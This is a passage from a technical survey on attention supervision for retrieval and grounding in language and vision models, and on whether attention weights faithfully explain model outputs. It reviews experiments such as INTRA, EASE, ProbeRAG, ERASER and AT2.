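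To search, the decoder first processes the question and the retrieval tokens while attending to ten passages that BM25 retrieved. A program then compares the decoder's queries at the retrieval tokens with all 759,000 passages in the collection. To score a passage, it finds the passage vector that best matches each query and adds up the match scores. The decoder answers from the four highest-scoring passages and BM25's top-ranked passage.

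The loss acts on these scores, not on the attention weights the decoder uses when it answers. The retrieval tokens aren't present at that point. Training can therefore change which passages the decoder receives, but not how it divides its attention among them.

INTRA's top five passages included all those needed for the answer on 70.1% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 54.8% for the best of the other retrievers. The decoder's answers exactly matched the correct one in 48.8% of cases with INTRA's passages, compared with 43.4% for the next best method. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, INTRA scored slightly lower than the best other retriever, with 53.7% against 55.1%. INTRA was trained on questions from all the datasets in the test, so the comparison somewhat favors it. It also depends on starting with ten BM25 passages. Without them, its HotpotQA figure fell from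 70.1% to 40.7%.

Storing the encoded passages saves time at the start of an answer, but that saving can disappear by the end. With 20 passages, INTRA produced its first token in 34 milliseconds, compared with 103 for a system that had to encode the passages again. But each later token took INTRA slightly longer, so it was a little slower overall by the end of a 128-token answer.

Hoffer and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the passages that INTRA ranked highly. For each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions, they gave the decoder 20 passages, then removed one passage at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer. Removing the top-ranked passage lowered the share of exact matches by 7.2 percentage points. Removing a passage ranked sixth to tenth made no measurable difference. The ranking therefore reflects what the decoder relies on, but the experiment can't show that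 training increased this reliance, because the decoder was frozen.

The scores were much less informative about the relative importance of the selected passages. A typical HotpotQA question needs one passage that contains the answer and another that links the question to it. Removing the answer passage reduced the correct answer's log probability by 6.05, while removing the linking passage reduced it by only 0.16. Yet when INTRA retrieved both, it gave the higher score to the passage the answer depended on more in just 47.3% of cases, no better than chance.

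## Does the training make answers depend more on the supplied evidence?

Hoffer and colleagues used a removal test to measure how much INTRA's answers depend on each passage. To find out whether attention supervision increases that dependence, researchers need to run such a test on two models that differ only in the attention loss.

Comparing the two models' accuracy isn't enough to show that training made answers depend more on the supplied evidence. MuDAF's large gains, for example, are consistent with its model relying more on the right passages, but training can raise accuracy in other ways. If training strengthened a model's memory of the Harwick timetable, the model would be more likely to answer 22:40, but its answer would depend less on the night-ferry sentence.

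A better test alters or hides the evidence. If the altered sentence gives 23:10 and the model answers 23:10, the answer almost certainly came from the context. Hiding any part of the input may lower accuracy, so a fair test also hides an irrelevant part of the same size and compares the two drops.

### Hiding the evidence in an image

Hu and colleagues test this most directly with EASE, a method for image questions. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. EASE builds on the algorithm DAPO, which uses only these rewards, and adds a loss on the attention from the answer's tokens to the image, averaged over all the heads of one layer two-thirds of the way up the network.

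EASE beat DAPO by 3.4 points on questions that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, compared with 1.6 points on the easiest ones. The gain was larger on hard questions even though the attention loss applied only to answers that earned a reward, about 47% of those sampled in training, and so could have given these questions too little supervision.

EASE scored higher than DAPO on all eleven benchmarks with all three models. Its average score was 78.8 to DAPO's 75.7 with Qwen3-VL-4B, 73.4 to 70.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 80.9 to 78.4 with Qwen3-VL-8B. But when the loss was instead applied a quarter of the way up the network or at the last layer, Qwen3-VL-4B did worse than with DAPO alone.

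Hu and colleagues then took 1,000 held-out examples with marked evidence and hid either the evidence or another region of the same size and shape. They also asked the questions without any image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Input | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence hidden | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Another region hidden | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Question only | 12.8 | 12.5 |

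EASE, the supervised model, was clearly more sensitive to losing the evidence. Hiding the evidence rather than another region lowered EASE's accuracy by 65.2 points and DAPO's by 53.8. EASE's higher overall accuracy explains little of this 11.4-point difference. EASE did better than DAPO when another region was hidden, which accounts for 2.7 points, and worse when the evidence was hidden, which accounts for the other 8.7.

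The question-only results suggest that EASE relies less than DAPO on the rest of the picture when the evidence is hidden. In that condition, DAPO still scored 6.8 points higher than with no image, so it must have inferred some answers from what remained visible. EASE scored no higher with the evidence hidden than with no image. A loss on evidence regions is supposed to produce this result, though someone who wants good guesses from damaged photographs might prefer the DAPO model.

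In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues left the image intact but blocked the answer's attention to the evidence at the supervised layer, moving that attention to the rest of the image. As a control, they removed the same amount of attention from other regions. Accuracy with the evidence blocked was 2.8 points lower than in the control for DAPO and 6.1 points lower for EASE.

This comparison is harder to interpret because EASE gives the evidence more attention to begin with, so the experiment removed more attention from EASE than from DAPO. The control matches the amount removed within each model, but not between the two. EASE's larger drop may therefore come from losing more attention, even if each unit of attention matters no more than in DAPO.

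Blocking attention also had a far smaller effect than hiding the evidence, lowering EASE's accuracy by 7.9 points rather than 71.4. Most of the information must therefore reach the answer by other routes, such as other layers or tokens that had already picked it up in earlier layers. Still, EASE lost its lead over DAPO with attention blocked, scoring 74.4 to DAPO's 74.8. This suggests that attention at the supervised layer contributes to EASE's gain, although it carries only a small part of the information.

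Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two models' written reasoning on questions that both answered correctly. It chose EASE's reasoning in 83.3% of cases and DAPO's in 5.2%. The judge's input included the marked evidence, so this result shows that EASE's explanations match the evidence better. A model can write such an explanation without having used the evidence, so the masking test is the stronger result.

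### Following the context when memory disagrees

For text, the usual test is a context with altered facts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains models on such conflicts with a method called ProbeRAG:

1. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single statements, and a program drops those least similar to the question.
2. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, predicts which statements contradict what the model remembers. The program puts markers around them.
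3. Fine-tuning adds a loss that rewards attention to the marked statements.

The attention loss is 1 minus the attention weight, averaged over every marked token and every token that can attend to it. Because the weights add up to 1, the average weight on a ten-token statement can't exceed 0.1, so the loss can't fall below 0.9 however well training goes. Like squared error, this loss also corrects bad mistakes slowly. Its gradient on the night ferry's score in the earlier example would be −0.09 instead of −0.9.

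The results are still good. ConFiQA asks questions about passages with altered facts. Without the passage, Llama-3.1-8B gives the altered answer in about 2% of cases, so a high score means the answers come from the context. The table shows exact-match percentages for the hardest part of ConFiQA, which has several altered facts per passage, and for two other tests with conflicting contexts.

| Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA | FaithEval | SQuAD |
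|---|---|---|---|
| As released, with context | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| ProbeRAG without the attention step | 80.4 | 50.9 | 40.2 |
| Complete ProbeRAG | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

The attention step improved results in all 15 combinations of three models and five test sets, by 3.6 to 16.3 points. On ConFiQA, which also supplied the training questions, most of the improvement came from the rest of the method. But on FaithEval and SQuAD, Llama did worse than the released model until the attention step was added.

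This ablation may overstate what the loss contributes. The attention step is fine-tuning with the loss included, so if removing the step also removed the fine-tuning, the drop combines both effects. Removing the probe or the first filtering step lowered Llama's scores about as much on most of the tests, so the gains can't be attributed separately to each part.

A more informative experiment varied only the weight of the attention loss. As the weight increased, attention to the conflicting statements rose and then levelled off at around 0.5. Accuracy peaked when the attention loss made up 10 to 30% of the total. Beyond that point, more attention to those statements made the answers worse. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* suggests that the model then neglects the question and the rest of the context.

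*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention much less directly. It trains a model on the model's own answers. The model first answers each question with and without the supporting passage, and learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the passage. It then learns to prefer its current answers to those of its previous version. A separate model scores how well the passage supports each answer, and a filter removes pairs of answers whose scores are too close.

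To measure attention, they use the lookback ratio, which compares the average weight on a context token with the average weight on a token the model has already written. The ratio is 0.5 if the two averages are equal, and higher if the context gets more. In one example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.75 after training. The attention-based version of the method puts this ratio into the preference loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\, m\, r^{k}\right)$$

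Here σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant, and $m$ measures how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. $r$ is the preferred answer's lookback ratio divided by the average over the dataset, and $k$ is 3 or 7, depending on the model. If an answer's ratio is 10% above average and $k = 3$, then $r^k$ is about 1.33, so training on that pair starts out a third stronger than it would with an average ratio.

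Early in training, this loss mostly makes the model learn faster from answers that already drew heavily on the context. It sets no target for the attention weights. In an ablation across three models and five tests in which the prompt contradicts what the model probably memorized, adding the attention factor raised the score in eight of 15 comparisons and lowered it in seven. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 43.2% to 50.4% on the hardest part of ConFiQA, but Mistral-7B fell from 54.8% to 42.7% on MemoTrap.

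Preference training without the attention factor had a larger and more consistent effect. It raised Llama-3-8B's score from 73.5% to 90.1% on NQ-Swap, where a substituted name or number in the passage contradicts the well-known answer. Adding the factor lowered the score to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues find that the factor speeds up the first rounds of training, a smaller benefit than making the final model more faithful.

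### Better grounding without a loss on the weights

Preference training is one of several ways to make answers follow the context without training the attention weights. Some of these methods still use knowledge about attention heads. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) masks 100 retrieval heads to make a model write unfaithful answers. The mistakes resemble those that models make naturally, such as adding details that no document contains.

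The method, RHIO, then trains a model on labelled faithful and unfaithful answers. The model answers questions under the "faithful" label, while a program lowers the probability of words that the "unfaithful" label would make more likely. The documents supported 73.0% of a Llama-2-7B model's statements after training on faithful answers alone. Adding the labelled unfaithful answers raised this to 80.0%, and adjusting the word probabilities raised it to 82.4%, about the same as GPT-4o.

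The documents can support a statement that doesn't depend on them, because the model may have remembered the fact. A model can also become more faithful by leaving things out. On questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the 7B model's coverage of the reference answer's claims fell from 47.9% to 42.1%. But human raters found the 13B version both better supported and more complete than the same model trained on faithful answers alone.

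Training can also teach a model to treat a long context like a short one. *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains Mistral-7B on each long document and on a copy in which mask tokens replace the irrelevant parts. It adds a contrastive loss that makes the final vectors of the two versions more similar and those of different documents less similar. The loss compares whole texts, so it doesn't specify where any head should attend.

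On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, training with the human-marked evidence raised F1 from 48.7 to 59.6. Nearly all of the gain came from the filtered copies, since the model reached 59.5 without the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss mattered more on questions with one correct document among 50, where adding it raised exact matches from 39.0% to 43.4%, though that is a difference of only 22 answers out of 500. Wu and colleagues tested accuracy, so their results don't show whether the answers depended more on the evidence.

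*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) places a relevant passage before each answer in the training data and computes the ordinary text loss only on the answer, with no extra loss. Models trained this way relied more on the supplied context than ordinary instruction-tuned models did.

Few papers compare these methods directly with attention losses. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares ProbeRAG with CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the context. On the hardest part of ConFiQA with Llama, ProbeRAG scored 87.7% and CANOE scored 74.2%. ProbeRAG still scored 80.4% without its attention step, so the attention loss accounts for only about half of its lead.

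Finding the evidence more reliably may also change the answers very little. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* trains a model to write out the supporting passages. A program then uses the model's attention to select evidence and marks it for a second model, which answers the question. On spoken questions from SQuAD, this training raised the F1 of the selected evidence from 43.5 to 80.0, but the accuracy of four answering models rose by only 0.3 to 2.0 points. These models had the full context either way and already answered at least 80% of the questions correctly, so better markers could add little.

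Hybrid models can also use their context without attending to it, because they combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of everything read so far. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught such models to rely on attention and neglect the summary. The paper added a second training pass in which the answer's tokens can't attend to the context, so the information has to come through the recurrent layers.

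This loss is the ordinary text loss with part of the attention blocked, so it doesn't train attention weights towards any entry. It raised a hybrid Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy on six question-answering datasets from 34.6% to 38.5%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 22.8% when the context could reach the answer only through the recurrent layers, but fell slightly, from 25.0% to 23.7%, when it could do so only through attention. The model made better use of its context but depended less exclusively on attention, so someone reading its attention weights would miss part of what it used.

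### Would any extra loss have helped?

An added loss can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the labels. It may act as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers can test for this by training the model with the same loss but deliberately wrong labels. If the gains remain, better use of the evidence can't have caused them.

In visual question answering, models often learn to guess from the question. For example, a model might learn that bananas are usually yellow and answer without using the picture. Several methods were meant to prevent this by making answers more sensitive to the image regions that people had marked as important. They did well on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and testing.

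Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, retrained models with these methods using irrelevant and random regions, and accuracy improved about as much as with the correct ones. They concluded that the losses had raised accuracy by discouraging the models from memorising typical answers, and showed that a simple penalty without any marked regions did nearly as well. Those methods acted on gradients rather than attention weights, but with an attention loss too, higher accuracy alone does not show that answers depend more on the supplied evidence.

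Among recent attention losses, EASE has the clearest control of this kind. As described earlier, boxes in random places left the model worse than the same training without an attention loss, and boxes moved off the evidence did about as much harm. The benefit of EASE's loss therefore depends on its labels, unlike that of the earlier methods.

However, this control doesn't fully show how much of EASE's gain comes from the evidence. Wrong boxes pull attention away from what the model needs, and that harm could hide a small benefit from regularisation. A target that spreads attention evenly over the image might separate the two effects better. Repeating the masking test on a model trained with wrong boxes would also help show whether its answers still become more dependent on the evidence.

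The ProbeRAG paper reports something close to a wrong-label control. With a probe that was right only 49.6% of the time, Llama's F1 on FaithEval was 60.3, compared with 61.7 without a probe and 74.4 with the standard probe. The method therefore needs accurate labels. But the probe also determines where the markers go in the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss. For MuDAF, Liu and colleagues varied which heads they trained but kept the passage labels correct, so their experiment doesn't answer the objection.

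Methods without an attention loss need similar controls. Ma and Okazaki train a model to avoid answers produced with certain attention heads masked. Besides the random heads mentioned earlier, they tried masking only non-retrieval heads to produce these answers. Averaged over five context lengths, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 52.1 to 54.1 when the answers came from masking retrieval heads and to 52.9 when they came from masking non-retrieval heads, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on retrieval heads.

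The benefit specific to retrieval heads appeared in tasks where a model has to refer back to particular passages. With 128,000 tokens of context, masking retrieval heads improved the score for ranking passages from 13.7 to 18.2, while masking other heads lowered it to 11.4. The score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3 with retrieval heads masked, but only to 3.5 with other heads masked. Both kinds of masking improved summaries, and masking other heads helped slightly more.

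Lee and colleagues ran a comparable check by reversing their restriction, so that the extra training pass blocked the recurrent route and left attention open. Qwen3.5's accuracy then rose by 1.0 point instead of 3.9. The accuracy of Nemotron-H, another hybrid model, rose by 3.1 points instead of 5.2, so more than half of its gain appeared even when the extra loss strengthened attention, the route the model already favoured.

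## Do attention weights explain a model's output in the first place?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether highlighting the words with the most attention shows why a model gave its answer. They have mostly debated ordinary attention, which isn't trained to match labelled evidence. The debate is also relevant to supervised attention, because supervision changes which words get attention but not how the network turns attention into an output.

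### Two experiments that raised doubts

Jain and Wallace worked with small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results in a single attention step. If the attention weights explain the output, the most heavily weighted words should also matter most by other measures. Jain and Wallace measured leave-one-out importance, which is how much the output changes when they delete a word, and gradient importance, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word's input.

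"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of input words by attention weight with their rankings by gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradient importance and about 0.30 with leave-one-out importance. On questions about CNN news articles, the averages were 0.20 and 0.16. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed more closely with each other than with attention on every dataset but one, so random noise in the rankings probably doesn't explain the weak match.

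Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In a review that called a film a waste of time, the original weights were highest on the word "waste". With different weights that were highest on "was", the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. The two words can't both be mainly responsible for the same score. On many other texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. A few telling words determine the positive cases there, and moving attention off them did change the output.

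Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In the vast majority of cases it didn't, even in networks that typically divided their attention among ten sentences or fewer. This isn't conclusive, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the classifier could reach the same decision without the one it weighted most.

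In their next test, which is harder to dismiss, they removed items in descending order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated the process in descending order of gradient. If attention identified what the decision depended on, few removals should have been enough. But in all 16 networks that let words exchange information before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

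### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute it.

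To make the test fairer, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere:

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a' \,\|\, a)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $a$ are the first network's predictions and attention weights, $\hat{y}'$ and $a'$ are the second's, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. This loss pushes the weights away from a target, which is the opposite of attention supervision.

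The training partly succeeded. On film reviews, the second network was as accurate as the first, with an F1 of 0.906 against 0.902, although its weights differed from the original ones by more than half the maximum possible distance. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that quite different weights can produce the same predictions, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand.

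They also showed that some of the original datasets were poor tests. On news articles, a network forced to give every word equal weight scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one that learned its weights. If a network hardly needs its attention weights, changing them will have little effect.

Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the first network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of the network trained to attend elsewhere. Ordinary attention therefore picks out informative words. But a word can be informative for a second classifier even if the first didn't rely on it, so this result is stronger evidence that the weights are useful than that they are faithful.

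Both sides accept that a model can make the same prediction with different attention weights, at least in text classification, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training failed to produce different weights in question answering or in deciding whether one sentence implies another, so the weights may be less arbitrary in those tasks.

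All these networks are old and small. They have one or two attention layers, and the last one feeds the classifier directly, so their attention weights should be easier to interpret than those of a transformer with a thousand heads.

### Why a large weight can have little influence

An attention head multiplies each entry's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so an entry's influence depends on both its weight and its value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the title of a web page and 0.1 to the night-ferry sentence. As before, the first number in each value vector counts towards the answer "22:40" and the second towards "09:15".

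| Entry | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page title | 0.9 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.18) | 0.17 |
| Night-ferry sentence | 0.1 | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.83 |

The output is (0.4, 0.18), which favours 22:40. The entry with a ninth of the title's weight has more than twice its effect. The last column uses a measure from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*:

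$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (a_j v_j)}{\|o\|^2} = a_j \, \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \cos(o, v_j)$$

An entry's contribution is its attention weight, multiplied by the length of its value vector relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between the two. Like attention weights, contributions add up to 1, but they can be negative.

Real models contain many entries like the page title. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that commas, full stops and the token that separates two passages receive a lot of attention in BERT but contribute little, because their vectors are short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other.

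Attention sinks follow the same pattern. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant to it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how the surplus weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. The head therefore leaves the running state almost unchanged, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains.

But a reader can't ignore every sink, because the same pattern of weights can affect the output differently in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks within images. In most models that had them, these sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing the sinks drastically changed the output's direction.

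Value vectors can also cancel. Suppose a head gives 0.45 of its attention to the day-ferry sentence, with the value (0, 1), 0.45 to a notice that the day ferry isn't running, with the value (0, −1), and the remaining 0.1 to the night-ferry sentence, with the value (4, 0). The first two cancel, so the output is (0.4, 0) and the night ferry's contribution is 1. But without the notice, the softmax would raise the day ferry's weight to 0.82 and the night ferry's to 0.18, and the output of (0.73, 0.82) would favour 09:15. Contributions describe how a sum was formed, but they don't always show what would happen if an entry were missing.

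An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an item counted for or against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most heavily weighted item and checked whether the model became less confident. In many cases it became more confident, so the item had counted against the answer. Their tests included two transformers that answer questions about images, and plain attention weights were among the worst of the nine explanation methods they compared.

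### Mixed positions, other heads and other routes

The vector at a position usually contains information from other positions as well. An early layer might copy "22:40" into the vector at the full stop that ends the night-ferry sentence. If a later head then collected the time from there, its weights would highlight the full stop rather than the time itself.

The 2019 experiments already contain evidence of this. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step, the average rank correlation (τ) between attention and gradient importance on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that attention did roughly as well as gradients, or better, when no information passed between words before the attention step.

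*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a similar result in small language models. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens later, so the models did use such tokens. But raising the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head increased attention to them by 16 to 24% with no overall benefit. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama showed no effect, a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed signs of harm, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

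They conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. But the intervention was crude, and they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Pushing every head towards every comma also differs from pushing a few heads towards the right passage, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from attention supervision.

Even an accurate account of one head leaves out the rest of the network. The departure time may have come from another head or from the model's memory, as in the earlier Harwick examples. This is why blocking attention to the evidence at one layer did far less harm in the EASE experiments than hiding the evidence.

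### How to test an explanation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for explanations, proposed two tests that apply to any method of highlighting text. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the whole input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted part:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

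Suppose a model gives "22:40" a probability of 0.90 after reading the whole ferry page. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability drops when the model reads the page without the highlighted part, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it drops when the model reads only the highlighted part, so lower is better.

| Highlighted sentence | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
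|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night ferry | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Cafés | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The night-ferry sentence is the better explanation on both tests, but the tests can disagree. If the page gave the departure time twice, highlighting one mention would still be sufficient, yet removing that mention would hardly lower the probability. Highlighting the whole page would score well on both tests, so DeYoung and colleagues compare methods that highlight the same number of words, and average the scores over several highlight lengths.

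A test of plausibility instead compares the highlights with words that people have marked. The film reviews in ERASER show that the two tests can give different results. DeYoung and colleagues used four methods to rank the words for the same BERT-based classifier. One method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Agreement with the words people marked is scored from 0 to 1.

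| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human choices best, but the classifier depended more on the words that LIME picked. Someone who judged these rankings by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful one. Attention was much better than chance here, but on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 of a random ranking. LIME scored 0.212.

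LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from altered texts, which the tests also use. Altered texts also weaken the tests more generally, because a review with its key words cut out, or reduced to six scattered words, is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's output may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss a gentler version that blanks out tokens at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its importance score. They point out that a method that gives high scores then keeps more of the text and looks better than it is. They correct this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same share of tokens on average. This makes the comparison fairer, but the altered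 texts are still unnatural.

### What the weights of larger models reveal

Cunningham and Muça Cirone applied both tests to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in each layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Plain attention weights gave the least faithful ranking on both tests. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors helped, and taking direction into account helped most.

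In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in the tokens' contributions. Much of the mismatch came from the first token, the usual attention sink. Without it, the weights explained 44.9%, and weights combined with direction explained 83.4%. So for ordinary tokens, the weights are informative but leave more than half of the variance unexplained. These figures also don't account for how later layers change the result.

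In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights can predict how an answer changes when part of the context is removed. Averaging the weights over all heads worked poorly for some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. An average mixes heads that attend to different things. When the question was about the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to the three distances in the match report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

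Their method, AT2, instead learns how far to rely on each head:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ gives to a source $s$, such as a sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_h$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, blocked random parts of the context 32 times in each, and fitted the scores to the changes in the answer's probability. On new examples, AT2 then predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer.

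Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so a head that is informative on one kind of question tends to be informative on others. A modern model's attention weights can show a good deal about what its answer depends on, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to run the model 64,000 times with parts of the context blocked to learn which heads were informative.

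## Does supervision make attention a more faithful explanation?

If attention supervision works, the trained weights will look plausible, but they are a faithful explanation only if the output also depends on the words people marked.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The crew were rude. We sailed in March." and gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative. People mark "rude" as the evidence. One version of the classifier relies on "rude", while another relies on "March" because most complaints in its training data came from that month. In both versions, one head attends mainly to "crew". Attention supervision then moves that head's attention to "rude" and changes nothing else.

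| Word the classifier relies on | Word the head highlights | Probability without the highlighted word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | crew (before training) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| rude | rude (after training) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| March | crew (before training) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| March | rude (after training) | 0.85 | 0.05 |

If the classifier relies on "rude", the highlight becomes faithful, although the classifier works exactly as before. If it relies on "March", the highlight is just as convincing but explains almost nothing, and readers who see only the highlighted word can't tell which word the classifier relies on. Supervision might also teach the classifier to stop relying on "March", as researchers hope, but checking this requires a separate test.

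### A retriever trained to attend to evidence

Vargas and colleagues report such tests for CERA, their retriever for clinical trial reports. A typical question is how an anti-smoking programme affected people's knowledge of tobacco, compared with no programme. Experts marked the passage that answers each question, and the retriever has to rank this evidence above the rest of the report. CERA starts from Contriever, an existing retriever that turns each text into a single vector, and trains it with two losses that act on different things.

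The triplet loss acts on the vectors. It compares the question $q$ with a chunk $c^+$ that contains evidence and a chunk $c^-$ from the same report that doesn't:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(q, c^-) - \cos(q, c^+) + 0.2\bigr)$$

The triplet loss is zero once the evidence chunk's cosine similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the wrong chunk's. For the wrong chunks, Vargas and colleagues use the five in the report that a program rates most subjective. The loss sets no target for the attention weights.

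The attention loss is a KL loss on the last layer's head-averaged attention from a special token whose vector represents the whole chunk. The target is the marked evidence, weighted by part of speech as described earlier.

In the table, Recall@1 is the average share of a question's evidence chunks that the retriever ranked first. Token F1 measures how well the highlighted words match the marked ones. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate a more faithful explanation.

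| Retriever | Recall@1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever as released | 0.021 | 0.520 | 0.173 | 0.427 |
| Triplet loss only | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.106 | 0.207 |
| Both losses, λ = 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.529 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Both losses, λ = 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.528 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

Vargas and colleagues conclude that aligning attention with human evidence improves faithfulness. The sufficiency scores support this, but at least two thirds of the total improvement came from the triplet loss. Comprehensiveness got worse with the triplet loss and stayed well below Contriever's original level in both versions with the attention loss. Retrieval also got worse, especially with the larger λ.

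If training makes a retriever's score less sensitive to any change in the text, sufficiency improves and comprehensiveness gets worse, whichever words the attention highlights. The triplet loss may have had this effect. Lower sensitivity can't fully explain the effect of the attention loss, which cut sufficiency by a further 40 to 55% while comprehensiveness rose slightly. But the rise is only about 0.01 and could easily be chance, since all these results come from one dataset and one random seed.

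The attention loss also barely changed which words the retriever highlighted, raising token F1 by at most 0.005. This may be because the second softmax in the loss formula limits each token's share to about 2% in a text of 128 tokens, as calculated earlier.

The second softmax also weakens the training signal. If a single head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens and one of them is the target, an ordinary KL loss gives the target's score a gradient of −0.99. The second softmax reduces that gradient to −0.008.

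If the highlights hardly changed, the sufficiency scores probably improved because the retriever now scores fragments of text differently. Testing all four retrievers with the same highlighted words would help settle this, because any difference would then come from the retrievers and not from their highlights.

### What a better sufficiency score can mean

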